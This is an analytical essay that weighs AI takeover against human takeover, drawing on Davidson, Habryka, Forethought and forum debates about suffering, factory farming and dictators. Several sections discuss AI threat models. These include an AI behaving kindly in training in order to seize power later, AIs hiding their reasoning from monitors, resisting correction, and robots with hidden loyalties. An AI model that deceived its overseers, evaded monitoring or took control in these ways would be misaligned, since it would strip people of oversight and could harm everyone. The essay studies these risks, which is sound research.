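He would escape the collective-action problem. One shopper who pays more hardly affects how many chickens suffer, and a farmer who treats his birds better may lose business to one who doesn't. This could explain why someone would vote for Proposition 12 and keep buying the cheapest eggs until it took effect. Voluntary promises have the same weakness. World Animal Protection, a campaigning charity, found in 2025 that fast-food companies were falling short of their chicken-welfare pledges, with the least progress on switching breeds.

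*Broiler flocks in production systems with slower-growing breeds and reduced stocking density* describes a shift across Dutch retail chains, which began setting their own welfare standards in 2012 and now sell only meat from slower-growing chickens. Shoppers evidently tolerate this, although the chains no longer offer them cheaper chicken. The chains still allowed 30 to 38 kilograms of chicken per square metre, about three times the level the European experts recommended.

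Governments have sometimes paid far more than this to end a wrong. Bentham's Bulldog, drawing on MacAskill's history of abolition, notes that slavery was profitable and growing when Britain abolished it, and that compensating the slave owners cost about 40% of the treasury's annual spending. Activists first had to persuade people that slavery should end. A ruler with lasting control could end factory farming by decree, but if he chose not to, voters couldn't replace him.

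### When slight concern would be enough

Optimism about a post-scarcity future, in which machines make almost everything cheap, starts from these low prices. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, a 2026 forum post that is otherwise fairly gloomy, argues that animals live badly mainly because treating them well costs money. As people grow richer, that cost becomes trivial, and most people already care about animals a little, so they could give every chicken a good life without becoming any kinder. Oliver Habryka applies similar reasoning to rulers in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*. He thinks a "cosmically minuscule" amount of concern would be enough to avoid suffering, and that people with healthy minds are unlikely to lack it completely.

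Whether slight concern is enough depends on how much of its resources a ruler would give up and how much the painless method costs. Take three invented rulers, none of whom wants anyone to suffer:

- An *indifferent AI* would give up nothing to prevent suffering.
- A *mildly caring AI* would give up a millionth of its resources, for any mind that it believes can suffer.
- An *ordinary selfish human* would give up a thousandth, but only for people and for the animals he is fond of.

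The mildly caring AI will pay for the painless method if it costs a ten-millionth of everything the ruler owns, but not if it costs a ten-thousandth. A human ruler who cares about the victims will pay a ten-thousandth, but not a hundredth. The indifferent AI won't pay any amount.

Growing richer solves the problem only for a ruler whose wants stop growing. People can eat only so much chicken, so a human who controlled 20 billion galaxies could turn every farm into a paradise for a negligible share of what he owned. If an AI instead used all 20 billion galaxies to pursue a scope-sensitive goal, and painless methods were 1% less efficient, it would lose the equivalent of 200 million galaxies by avoiding suffering. The mildly caring AI would give up only 20,000, so the suffering would continue. The loss would also have been 1% when the AI controlled a single data centre, because it grows in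 proportion to the AI's resources. The selfish human would be in the same position if he wanted ever more of something that painful methods produced more efficiently. Someone who cared more about suffering might offer to compensate the ruler for the loss, but if the ruler controls everything, nobody else has anything to offer.

Low prices also make other preferences matter more. In the forum post, a millionaire can buy a year's supply of ordinary meat for $10, or pay $10.25 for a year's supply of *cultivated meat*, which is grown from cells without raising an animal. The 25 cents won't affect his choice, but his slight concern for chickens still has to outweigh any preference he has for meat from a real animal. Bentham's Bulldog reports that most people in the US and UK say they would try cultivated meat, that only about 13% would prefer it, and that several American states have banned it.

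Bentham's Bulldog guesses that there is an 80% chance that someone will develop good cultivated meat and a 70% chance that it would then replace factory farming, which gives 56% overall. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* accepts the 80% for a world with transformative AI but puts the chance of people switching at 40%, which gives 32%. The two estimates differ only in their guesses about whether people would switch. Today's surveys are weak evidence on this, since people often warm to a technology once they can use it. Cultivated meat also has practical problems to solve first. Rethink Priorities' *AI and Cultivated Meat* finds that AI could help the industry a great deal, but that scarce data, secretive companies and a lack of funding are holding it back.

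Neither AI ruler wants to eat meat. A commenter on the forum post compares the future to mining Venus, where a company would do better to send robots, which don't eat meat, than to spend a fortune making the planet habitable for human miners. Similarly, an AI that had no use for people would probably have no use for farms, though one that kept people around might let them go on farming.

Only the selfish human has a reason of his own to take factory farms to other planets. Bentham's Bulldog estimates how bad that could be by multiplying today's 80 billion land animals a year by 10²¹ stars, 1,000 planets or artificial habitats per star, and a trillion years. The result is 8 × 10⁴⁶ animals. The estimate assumes that people will settle the stars in bodies like ours and keep eating as we do, which many commenters on the forum post think unlikely. Even a human who insists on eating real animals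 could, in a world of great abundance, let them live happily in a pasture until the day they die instead of raising them in broiler barns.

### Does the perfect cow feel anything?

Habryka also has an argument that doesn't rely on concern. He reasons that if a ruler creates something for a purpose, advanced technology will eventually produce an extreme version with everything irrelevant to that purpose removed. The ideal cow for producing meat would be a mass of muscle and fat cells growing by themselves, or more likely something resembling a factory, and it wouldn't be sentient. Habryka expects the same of algorithms. Suffering probably exists because it helped animals survive and reproduce, so a mind built from scratch for a different purpose wouldn't inherit it.

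This argument matters most for the indifferent AI, because nothing else would stop it from causing suffering. If Habryka is right, even that AI might fill the galaxies with machinery that feels no pain.

Over decades of optimisation, farmers and breeders have made broiler chickens much better at producing meat, and the birds' lives have got worse. Riber and Wurtz (2024), in *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers*, report that growth increased by more than 400% between 1957 and 2005. Over the same period, the feed needed for each unit of growth fell by half, according to *Slower growth, indoor environmental enrichment, or covered veranda access*. Riber and Wurtz's review found that faster-growing chickens have more leg, skin and heart disorders, cope worse with heat and die more often.

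New technology didn't have to have that effect. Lewis Bollard, who works on farm animal welfare at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, observes that the meat industry quickly adopted antibiotics and mechanised slaughter because they made it more efficient. It has largely avoided inventions that mainly benefit the animals, such as a vaccine that replaces surgical castration, or tests that identify male chicks in the egg so that hatcheries don't have to kill them after they hatch.

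Habryka could answer that breeders had to start with a bird that evolution had already made capable of suffering, and never got close to the ideal. That is a good answer about where optimisation ends, but it leaves open how long the suffering would last before then. A ruler with superhuman AI might replace chickens with vats of cells in a few years, or might stop at a slightly better chicken if the vats weren't worth building.

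Raising animals might still be the most efficient way to produce some kinds of meat. Cultivated meat could be cheaper because animals use feed for bones, movement and thinking, but some animals waste less than others. The forum post points out that shrimp need less than two kilograms of feed for each kilogram they gain, so farming shrimp may always be cheaper than cultivating their meat.

Developers don't build today's AI systems from scratch in Habryka's sense, either. They train a network by repeatedly making whatever adjustments improve its performance, which is closer to breeding a chicken than to designing a factory. If something like pain helped a system learn or avoid damage, training might produce it without anyone intending to. Nobody knows whether that can happen, but Bollard cites a survey of 166 consciousness researchers in which most thought it at least probable that machines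 could be conscious.

The indifferent AI would keep a painful design if the pain was useful and remove the pain if it wasted energy. The mildly caring AI would look for a painless design and accept it if it worked nearly as well. The selfish human would probably leave the engineering to his AI systems, so the result would depend on whether he had told them to avoid suffering, and in which kinds of mind.

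### Minds that are useful, and minds that don't count

Although meat can be made without a cow, some purposes may require a mind. A ruler who simulates his rivals to predict them wants the simulations to behave as the rivals would, including when they are frightened or in pain. The simulations might not have to feel anything. A good poker player can guess what a nervous opponent will do without becoming nervous, and an efficient forecaster might use similar shortcuts. Habryka's argument gives some reason to expect shortcuts, since a complete mind contains a lot that the forecaster doesn't need. But if only complete minds could provide the last bit of accuracy, the indifferent AI would run them. The mildly caring AI would too, unless that accuracy was worth less to it than a millionth of its resources. The selfish human would run them if he regarded them as software.

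One commenter on Habryka's essay worries less about a sadistic ruler than about one who is indifferent to some group of minds. Such a ruler would choose the harmful option if efficiency, ignorance, curiosity or taste favoured it even slightly. As an example of taste, the commenter describes a ruler who loves authentic wilderness and doesn't mind what happens to the animals in it. The commenter adds that slight concern would prevent the harm only if the sacrifice were tiny and the ruler had no other motive for causing it.

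Habryka replied that a ruler who was completely indifferent to a class of beings would have no reason to create them. Broiler chickens are a strong counterexample. Most shoppers barely think about them, yet European farmers raise 6 billion a year because people want the meat. Indifference keeps a ruler from creating minds only when they are useless to him, so Habryka's reply depends on the claim that the most useful minds won't be able to suffer.

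Forethought worries that a human ruler might persuade himself that digital minds are mere tools. Better information might correct him, but it wouldn't help with the indifferent AI, which might know exactly which of its processes were in agony and do nothing.

The mildly caring AI would have to decide how much to give up when it wasn't sure whether a simulation could suffer. If it put the chance at 10% and reduced the amount in proportion, it would give up a ten-millionth of its resources instead of a millionth. It would still prevent some suffering, but only where doing so took very few resources.

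The selfish human would spend a thousand times as much as the mildly caring AI on victims he recognised, and nothing on the others. He would be the safer ruler if most of the minds at risk resembled people or dogs, but the AI's much weaker concern would protect more of them if most were faceless digital workers that never complained and were useful to him.

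## Davidson's comparison of AI and human takeover

So far this report has compared AI and human rulers with invented values. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, asks what values a real AI or human ruler would probably have, given how AIs and humans acquire their values and that this ruler chose to seize power. He posted *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong on 10 January 2025, describing it as rough notes, and later revised it. In both versions he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

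### Kinder on average

Davidson begins by comparing the average human with the average AI. In the revised essay on Forethought's newsletter, he argues that people fall far short of their own moral standards because selfishness has often benefited them. Evolution favoured selfishness whenever our ancestors could get away with it, and people still gain from small selfish acts throughout their lives. Society tries to punish bad behaviour, but people can't read each other's thoughts or watch each other all day.

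AI developers have much more control. They can monitor a model constantly during training, inspect some of its reasoning, and put enormous effort into rewarding it for being honest, kind and open-minded. Davidson finds today's models humbler and more cooperative than most people, and expects future ones to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. He accepts that such an AI might still seek power, as many decent people do, and that developers might accidentally reward a superhuman AI for tricking them.

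One LessWrong commenter compared AI companies to restaurant chains, which often treat customers better than small restaurant owners do because they have more reputation to lose. That may explain why a company's AI behaves well while the company has customers. But an AI that had secured lasting control wouldn't need a good reputation, so its behaviour would depend on whether training had made it care about people or only about approval.

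### What seizing power reveals

An AI that takes over may be very different from a typical AI, so Davidson compares the average AI that would seize power with the average human who would. His graph has one curve for how good a human's values are likely to be and another for an AI's. The AI curve has a higher average but is much wider, because we know far less about what future AIs will value. A line marks how bad the values of a human or an AI must be for them to seize power. As Davidson draws the graph, the AIs with values bad enough to seize power would on average make worse use of the cosmos than the humans with such values.

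An invented example shows how AIs could have better values than humans on average, while the AIs that seize power have worse values than the humans who do. Suppose human values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, AI values follow one with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, and anyone who scores below −2 seizes power. About 2% of humans would seize power, with an average score of −2.4, compared with about 16% of AIs, with an average of −3.6.

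The two curves are wide for different reasons. The human curve is wide because people differ, so we would learn from a human takeover which kind of person had seized power. Future AIs might all be much alike, and their curve is wide mostly because we don't know which kind developers will build. Better research could narrow the AI curve before any takeover, but it wouldn't reduce the differences among people.

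Davidson then says that his argument is "not quite the right way to think about it". He argues that whether someone seizes power depends more on restraint, such as respect for the law and for other people's freedom, than on long-term goals. An agent that cares only about results has a reason to take over whether it wants to cure every disease or make paperclips. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, but only moderate evidence that they had given it bad goals.

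How moderate depends on whether the two kinds of failure tend to happen together. Suppose there is a 70% chance that an AI has good goals, and that it takes over whenever its restraint fails. If restraint fails in 20% of AIs with good goals and 40% of those with bad ones, an AI that has taken over has good goals with probability 0.14/(0.14 + 0.12), or about 54%. If it fails in 5% of the first group and 80% of the second, the probability drops to about 13%. Davidson gives a reason to expect something closer to the first case. Restraint may be unusually hard to teach, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being corrected, and that difficulty needn't make good goals harder to teach.

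His critics doubt that the failures are so separate. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the Forethought essay already expected any AI capable of taking over to have more or less random goals, so a takeover wouldn't change his opinion of its goals. He thinks the comparison depends on whether alignment, the task of giving AI the goals its makers intend, is easy or hard. If it is easy, he agrees that a takeover by a probably nice AI would be much better than one by a probably nasty human.

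The correction should apply to humans too, since a lack of restraint doesn't prove that someone's goals are cruel. An idealist might seize power because he is certain that he knows best. But Davidson thinks the person who ends up in charge is likely to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, ruthless manipulativeness and psychopathy. He offers no data on how strongly a takeover would select for these traits. 80,000 Hours adds that power could corrupt rulers who began with good intentions, since they would face no consequences if they stopped caring about everyone else. It also considers it possible, though perhaps not likely, that someone would take power reluctantly to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI.

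Davidson has some hope that even a nasty human ruler would mistreat people less, because people with dark traits often mistreat others to get something, and a ruler who already had everything would have less to gain. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that a dictator who was certain to stay in power wouldn't need to torture dissidents, but notes that spite and fanaticism would remain. The argument is therefore reassuring about most of what dictators do, but not about the people who would create hell.

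How a person takes power also affects who is likely to succeed. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), on AI-enabled coups, Davidson describes a head of state who insists during a crisis with China that military robots obey him, just as soldiers obey their commander-in-chief. He needs only enough power to silence people who object, not a brilliant secret plan. A company's leaders could instead build hidden loyalties into the AI they sell. A LessWrong commenter worried more about thieves. If a company kept a powerful model private but protected it badly, whoever gained control might be someone willing and able to steal it, and the commenter expected that to turn out worse than a typical AI takeover. With good security, the humans in control would probably be better people, while any AI that took over would still be one willing to scheme.

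### Mostly an argument about positive value

Nearly all of this comparison concerns how much good a ruler would do. The graph ranks rulers by how well they would use the cosmos, and Davidson's main fear about AI is that it would do something almost worthless with it. An AI could do very badly by that standard without making anyone suffer.

He says much less about the worst outcomes. He writes that humans are more likely than AIs to do "literally evil things due to sadism or revenge", which he labels "S-risk stuff". He adds that an AI with alien values wouldn't do such things, and that developers will try not to encourage such behavior. He also expects an AI to handle threats more competently than a human would, although a human could follow an AI's advice.

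Davidson's reassurance about cruelty is hard to combine with his doubt that an AI's values would be alien at all. He believes the world divides naturally into high-level concepts that both humans and AIs learn, so he expects an AI to pursue goals that people would recognise and broadly approve of. If he is right, AI rule would create more good, but an AI that learned human values could also learn punitive ones, such as the wish for hell. An AI with alien values is less likely to be cruel, but also less likely to create anything we would value.

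Another commenter defended the first half by listing reasons people hurt one another, including religious dogma, envy, curiosity, tradition and the belief that suffering gives life meaning. The commenter argued that an AI wouldn't start with all of these motives, and that causing suffering isn't useful for most goals in the way that money or computing power is. The commenter made an exception for AIs that humans deliberately train to share such motives.

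Neither point covers by-product suffering. Davidson worries that future training will give AIs drives that suit productive workers, such as avoiding anything that isn't strictly necessary for the task, and that AIs with such drives might create little of value. But such an AI might also refuse to spend extra resources on painless methods, as the indifferent AI did in the factory-farming example.

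### Goals from automated training

Davidson admits that he may be relying too much on the good behavior of today's models. They learned that behavior largely from human ratings, but he expects most future training to use *reinforcement learning* in automated environments, where a computer checks whether an AI has solved a programming problem or won a game. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. This training might teach an AI to want tidy code and steady progress, or even to dislike seeing the clock show that it is running late.

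A commenter, evhub, thought this could defeat the whole argument. He agreed with Davidson about worlds where alignment is easy, but expected that more training on outcomes, like that used for OpenAI's o1 model, would probably make alignment hard. Davidson replied that this certainly affects the chance of a takeover, and asked whether it also affects how bad one would be. Evhub thought it did. That seems right for this kind of training, since the same rewards could both teach an AI to break rules and determine what it wants to achieve by breaking them.

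The change in training has since happened. James Tillman wrote in Forethought's *ForeWord* in November 2026 that long chains of reasoning, which models learn mainly from automatically checked rewards, have probably sped up AI progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the obvious way to make AI skills transfer to new tasks is to train on a wide variety of environments with strange objectives. Nobody knows what such training would lead a much more powerful AI to value.

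One of Davidson's critics also cites *goal misgeneralisation*, where a system learns a different goal from the one its trainers had in mind. For example, an AI that was supposed to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. Another commenter answered that this shows only that an AI may not want what we intended, since a ruler is an ordinary human concept. The critic agreed that he had confused unintended goals with goals that are hard for humans to understand. He still expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to understand, but knew of no strong evidence for that. Research on how neural networks work provides some evidence against Davidson. When researchers replace part of a network with something that behaves as their plain-language explanation describes, the network often doesn't work.

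An AI that filled the galaxies with measuring rulers would score about 0 on Forethought's scale. The objection therefore mostly reduces how much good we should expect from AI rule. It raises the estimated risk of extreme suffering only if some of the unintended goals involve minds that can suffer.

Davidson suggests that developers could train an AI in a virtual company with simulated colleagues and customers, and sometimes assess how it treated them, rather than leaving it to write code alone with an automatic score. He thinks this would make the AI less likely to take over and better if it did. He expects AIs for counselling or teaching to receive a lot of training in kindness anyway, while those for logistics or engineering might receive very little.

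Developers also disagree about whether an AI should have values of its own. Greenblatt says OpenAI's public strategy is for its AI to pursue what the human operator wants, within limits, while Anthropic gives Claude more of its own idea of what is good. Some people at Anthropic think their approach is easier to do reliably, but Greenblatt is sceptical. An AI with decent values of its own might refuse to help with a coup, while an obedient AI could be more useful to a would-be dictator. But if the AI with its own values lost its restraint and took over itself, the future would depend on how decent those values were.

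### Training that rewards only the appearance of kindness

In the January version of the Forethought essay, Davidson wrote that AIs earn rewards only for "being nice and helpful", but in the revision he changed "being" to "appearing". The change matters because a clever AI that wanted paperclips would also behave kindly during training if it expected a chance to take over later. One critic argued that training therefore can't distinguish between the goals of very capable AIs, because they would all behave well enough to earn high rewards. Another suggested thinking of Claude as an alien who has landed on Earth and realised that people will kill it unless it is nice.

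A defender asked what it would mean for an AI to differ from a role it plays in every relevant situation. The defender would call Claude kind if it stayed kind even when it believed it had complete power over somebody. But no developer can safely let an AI take over the world to see what it does, and a simulated takeover is a good test only if the AI believes the takeover is real. Years of good behaviour under supervision may therefore reveal little about how an AI would behave after taking over, which is the situation that matters most.

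Davidson answers that developers can monitor AIs' thoughts as well as their actions, and might be able to *bootstrap* by using AIs they already trust to supervise slightly more capable ones. This could fail if an early AI in the chain were deceptive, or if later ones learned to hide their reasoning. Developers are still better placed than anyone judging a future dictator, whose thoughts nobody can monitor and who may have spent decades appearing kinder than he is.

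### Extinction, and a ruler who wants company

Critics also objected that an AI is much more likely than a human to kill everyone. Very few people want humanity to die out, but many of the goals an AI might have would lead to extinction. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that an AI might kill large numbers of people because doing so helps it take over, because it wants them dead, or because it wants to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Davidson's essay replies only briefly, saying that some humans may not care about human extinction either.

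Another commenter added that no human has ever had the power to replace everybody else, so we don't know how many would use it. Even Hitler needed other people's cooperation, and he might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone with AIs or with people he preferred. The critic answered that most human desires are about other people, such as wanting unconditional love or wanting everyone to cower in fear, and he doubted that AI companions would satisfy them.

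If Davidson is right, a human ruler is less likely to cause extinction but more likely to keep people alive as victims. Extinction scores 0, while a world of people living in permanent terror could score far below that. His argument therefore strengthens the case for human rule on positive value but weakens it on worst outcomes. He also pointed out that a bad human regime might one day improve, whereas extinction is permanent. People alive today have reason to fear being killed by an AI, regardless of the value of distant galaxies.

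How much a cruel human would damage the future also depends on how far his interests extend. One commenter expected most of the universe to be fairly good under a dictator, because few people have strong preferences about other galaxies. Places he could easily communicate with would be worse, and those he saw every day would be worst. Another commenter replied that people often have ugly beliefs about how everyone should live, and that a ruler who wanted to survive as long as possible would send machines to gather energy from every galaxy he could reach. The first commenter's prediction therefore fits a petty tyrant better than a fanatic or someone determined never to die.

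### Published guesses about lost value

Only a few people have tried to estimate how the value of the future depends on who controls it. In a 2023 forum debate, one participant guessed that AIs that took over would achieve 10–30% of the value of a future under human control, and that aliens would achieve 50–90%. His opponent guessed 100% for aligned AIs built immediately, 15% for unaligned ones, and 25% for unaligned ones built a century later. In another exchange from around that time, somebody rated human control as roughly four times as good as AI control, and control by himself as roughly three times as good as human control. A commenter in 2022 thought that if a more or less random person or group seized power, the future might lose 20 or 30% of its value or might end up far below zero. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) treats AI takeover as worth about 0.

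These people didn't claim to have studied the question carefully. The first participant in the 2023 debate had spent about a day on it, and his opponent hadn't thought much about the exact figures. Most of the estimates also compare AI with ordinary human control, in which many people share power, rather than with a dictator. One man believed he would rule three times as well as humanity, which suggests that a lot could depend on who the dictator was.

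Human takeover could be worse than AI takeover and still deserve less attention. On the podcast AXRP, Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups as perhaps the second most important risk from AI, after AI takeover. But he thought additional effort would do more good on coups, because fewer people work on them. A LessWrong commenter argued that alignment research makes the most difference in worlds where developers only just succeed or only just fail, and that AIs that only just failed to be aligned would probably keep some human values. If so, the AI takeovers that more research could prevent may be less bad than the average one.

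### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are invented, but they show how the two comparisons combine. Suppose human rule would achieve 30% of achievable good on average, with a 2% chance of vast suffering. AI rule would achieve 5%, with a 0.5% chance. AI rule is then about 17% as good as human rule on positive value, which is within the 10–30% range from the 2023 debate. Let w be the number of best feasible futures that one such catastrophe cancels, so that the catastrophe is worth −w on Forethought's scale. The expected values are:

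- Human rule: 0.30 − 0.02w
- AI rule: 0.05 − 0.005w

They tie when 0.25 = 0.015w, so w is about 16.7.

| w | Human rule | AI rule | Less bad or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.045 | Human |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0 | Human |
| 15 | 0 | −0.025 | Human |
| 16.7 | −0.03 | −0.03 | Tie |
| 50 | −0.70 | −0.20 | AI |
| 100 | −1.70 | −0.45 | AI |

At the point where the two rulers tie, both are already worse than an empty universe. If these numbers are right, anyone who prefers AI rule because it carries less risk of vast suffering must therefore think that an empty universe would be better than either. They could still reasonably prefer the AI when an empty universe isn't an option, since its score of −0.20 is much better than the human's −0.70.

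This doesn't happen with all numbers. Suppose human rule achieves a share G of achievable good with a catastrophe risk R, and AI rule achieves a smaller share g with a smaller risk r. They tie at w = (G − g)/(R − r), where each has value (gR − rG)/(R − r). That value is negative when G/g is greater than R/r. In the example, human rule achieves 6 times as much good as AI rule with 4 times the risk, so both have negative value at the tie.

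If human rule were only four times as good as AI rule, as the forum participant guessed, and the risks stayed the same, the two would tie at a value of exactly 0. If a human dictator instead achieved only 10% of the achievable good, twice as much as the AI, they would tie at a w of about 3.3, where both would still be worth about 0.03. AI rule would then be better than both human rule and an empty universe for any w between about 3.3 and 10.

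The size of w depends on how much weight suffering deserves and on how large the catastrophe is. If the catastrophe used as many resources as the best feasible future, and its suffering were as intense as that future's happiness, MacAskill's estimate that bads deserve 4 to 10 times the weight of goods would put w between 4 and 10. Human rule would then be less bad in the original example. If the suffering were twice as intense, w could be as high as 20, in which case AI rule would be less bad. For a strict negative utilitarian, no finite w is large enough, and the option with the lower risk of catastrophe is always preferable.

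### If reflection reduces the risk

The asymmetry of weight makes w larger, whereas agreement about terrible outcomes would reduce the 2% and the 0.5% if rulers acted on it, so it matters a great deal which rulers share that agreement.

| Effect of agreement | Human risk | AI risk | Tie | Value at the tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.5% | w ≈ 16.7 | −0.03 |
| Cuts human risk tenfold | 0.2% | 0.5% | None: human rule always wins | – |
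| Cuts both risks tenfold | 0.2% | 0.05% | w ≈ 167 | −0.03 |
| Cuts AI risk tenfold | 2% | 0.05% | w ≈ 12.8 | +0.04 |

If humans came to agree but AIs did not, a human ruler would create more good and carry less risk, so human rule would be better however bad the catastrophe was. This would hold even if the human risk fell by less than tenfold, because any cut of more than fourfold would bring it below the AI's.

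Agreement might not achieve even that if it failed to reach fanatics. If 1.2 of the 2 percentage points came from rulers who wanted to create hell, as in the earlier calculation from the survey, and reflection eliminated the rest of the human risk, the remaining 1.2% would still be more than twice the AI's 0.5%. AI rule would then be less bad once w exceeded about 36.

If agreement reduced both risks tenfold, AI rule would be less bad than human rule only for people who thought a catastrophe was more than 167 times as bad as the best future was good. At that threshold, both would still be worse than an empty universe, because the human risk would still be four times the AI's.

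An AI that had learned from human moral writing might also think carefully about suffering and come to share the agreement about the worst outcomes, while a dictator who refused to question himself did not. AI rule would then be better than the dictator's if w were above about 12.8, and better than an empty universe if w were below 100. People with a w between these values, who care a lot about suffering but not overwhelmingly, could prefer the AI and still be glad that the future existed.

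A human takeover could also turn into an AI takeover. Davidson described on AXRP how a president might stage a coup with robots that seemed loyal to him but secretly had other goals, and then lose power to them. Suppose there is a 40% chance of this, and that the AI would then rule as in the original example. The expected value of a human takeover becomes 0.6 × (0.30 − 0.02w) + 0.4 × (0.05 − 0.005w), or 0.20 − 0.014w. It still equals the value of AI rule at w = 16.7, but at every other value of w the difference between them shrinks by 40%, the same as the chance that the AI replaces the dictator. A higher chance would make the difference smaller still.

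## The dispute over Vladimir Putin's extrapolated values

Davidson expects whoever seizes the world to be nastier than most people. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubts that much of this nastiness would last once the ruler was safe and had time to think. In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, he asks what Putin, whom most of Habryka's readers consider evil, would do with the future if nobody could threaten his power and he could learn any fact and make himself smarter and wiser. Habryka argues that Putin would probably create a good world, and that it would be a bad mistake to prefer a much greater risk of an empty universe.

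Habryka raises the question because some people want the United States to race ahead with AI, fearing that China would otherwise build an AI that shares Xi Jinping's values. He would prefer an AI with his own values to one with Xi's, but he thinks it matters much more that some human's values shape the future at all.

### Putin without enemies

Like 80,000 Hours, Habryka thinks a ruler nobody could overthrow would have less reason to be cruel. A dictator who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy off cronies, crush rivals and rig elections, whether or not he enjoys it. Putin probably enjoys being admired, but people don't have to suffer in order to admire him.

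Habryka also thinks people reach the top mainly because they are competent, and puts Putin at around the 90th percentile for evil. Picking one ruler from Russia's roughly 140 million people is like halving the field 27 times. Picking someone from the cruellest tenth would take only three or four of those halvings, which leaves more than 20 for intelligence, patience and luck.

That reasoning assumes cruelty and competence are mostly separate. One commenter replied that a dictator's main skill is stopping his rivals from organising, and that Stalin did this by being paranoid. If the same trait makes a man both ruthless and successful, selecting for success also selects for ruthlessness.

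Putin presumably also has friends, people he loves, a sense of beauty and hopes for his country. Habryka expects that the vast majority of humans, including most bad ones, would want a future full of happy people with recognisably human lives. Those people might be the ruler's descendants, copies of him, or strange new minds that still had something human about them. Habryka doesn't rely on moral realism for this. He thinks that most animals and today's AI systems, left to develop their own values, would end up wanting something very different from what we want, and that even humans might diverge a good deal.

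But affection and moral concern can be very selective. *What is malevolence?*, an essay co-written by Althaus, notes that Hitler was a vegetarian for moral reasons and described animal slaughter to his colleagues at dinner to put them off meat. He apparently found animal suffering terrible while he was murdering millions of people.

In the comments, Habryka said he was at least 90% confident about Putin in particular, and put the chance that Putin has an active taste for torture at about 3%. Even a chance that low could affect the comparison with AI. If a 3% risk of vast suffering replaced the 2% in the invented example from the previous section, AI rule would become the less bad option once a catastrophe was bad enough to cancel out ten best feasible futures, instead of about 17. This assumes that a ruler with such a taste would always indulge it on a vast scale. Habryka's main conclusion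 is that Putin's future would be better than an empty one or one shaped by inhuman values because of all the good in it. Someone could accept that and still think an AI is less likely to produce the very worst outcome.

He doesn't want to hand the world to Putin, either. He would like many people's values to count, and he worries about rewarding whoever races fastest. He also considers whether it might be right to commit in advance to destroying everything, but only to stop people from winning if their own race for power had made disaster more likely.

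His critics disagreed with him about whether a man like Putin would reflect, what he would want if he did, and how much happiness it takes to make up for torture.

### Did dictators soften once they were safe?

If rulers are cruel mainly because they fear losing power, they should become gentler as their hold on it becomes more secure. Kaj Sotala, commenting on Habryka's essay, thinks the opposite has often happened. He cites Stalin and North Korea's Kim dynasty, who he thinks became more brutal and weirder as the checks on them disappeared. Stalin had beaten his main rivals in the Communist Party by the end of the 1920s, but the Great Terror didn't peak until 1937.

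Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes. Some of the behaviour they describe is hard to explain as a way of keeping power. After the failed attempt on his life in 1944, Hitler had the plotters hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. His minister Albert Speer reported that Hitler loved the film and had it shown again and again. The executions may have frightened other plotters, but rewatching the film didn't make Hitler any safer. Althaus and Baumann also write that Mao enjoyed watching torture and imitating the victims. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture people and ordered their loved ones to watch.

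Habryka distrusts such stories. He compares them to true-crime podcasts, which tend to exaggerate how depraved criminals are, and says that when he looks into reports of sadistic leaders, he can almost always trace them to propaganda. Althaus and Baumann concede that it is difficult to judge the personality of someone long dead, and that historians may notice signs of malevolence more readily in leaders who did great harm. They also acknowledge that war, instability and ideology could explain much of the killing.

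None of these dictators was ever safe in the way Habryka imagines, either. Stalin's own guards could have shot him on any day of the Great Terror, and he knew it. We can learn from history what rulers do when they have fewer rivals, but no ruler has yet been immortal and impossible to overthrow.

Some autocrats have behaved much better. Althaus and Baumann list Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew, Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain as rulers who came to power in fairly autocratic systems and used that power to do some good. Juan Carlos inherited most of Franco's powers in 1975 and helped turn Spain into a democracy. These examples suggest that a ruler's character matters a lot when few people can restrain him, so it would be a mistake to expect everyone who gained lasting control to behave the same way.

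The need to keep power can also make rulers treat their people better. As one commenter pointed out, today's dictators need most of their people to be healthy and educated enough to work and fight. Once machines can do the work and the fighting, a ruler who doesn't care about his subjects has no reason to feed them. The commenter thought Putin cares at least slightly about ethnic Russians, which might be enough to make them extremely rich, but wouldn't say the same of every world leader.

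Another commenter thinks a ruler may also come to love what he once did out of necessity, and might defend his ruthlessness long after he stopped needing it. The commenter thinks this explains much of what is wrong with the world. Habryka answered that reflection tends to remove such habits, because people get bored, imagine how their lives could have gone differently, and try not to let accidents of biography decide what they value.

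### How common is the wish to hurt people?

Psychologists define sadism as a tendency to enjoy causing or watching other people's suffering. *What is malevolence?* reports the answers of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries to a questionnaire about "dark" traits, such as sadism, callousness and spite. These are the shares who gave the darker answer to four of its questions:

| Answer | Share |
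|---|---|
| Would take a punch so that someone they dislike gets two | 21.1% |
| Would like to make some people suffer, even at the price of joining them in hell | 16.7% |
| Hurting people would not make them very uncomfortable | 11.8% |
| Do not find it hard to see someone suffer | 11.4% |

Perhaps four percentage points of the 16.7% came from insincere answers, but other respondents probably hid a wish they were ashamed of. The phrase "some people" in the question is a bigger problem, because someone who agrees may be thinking only of the stepfather who beat her. Habryka expects a grudge like that, against a particular person, to stay small however many galaxies she owns. The answers don't show how many people would want strangers to suffer, or would want more victims if they had more resources.

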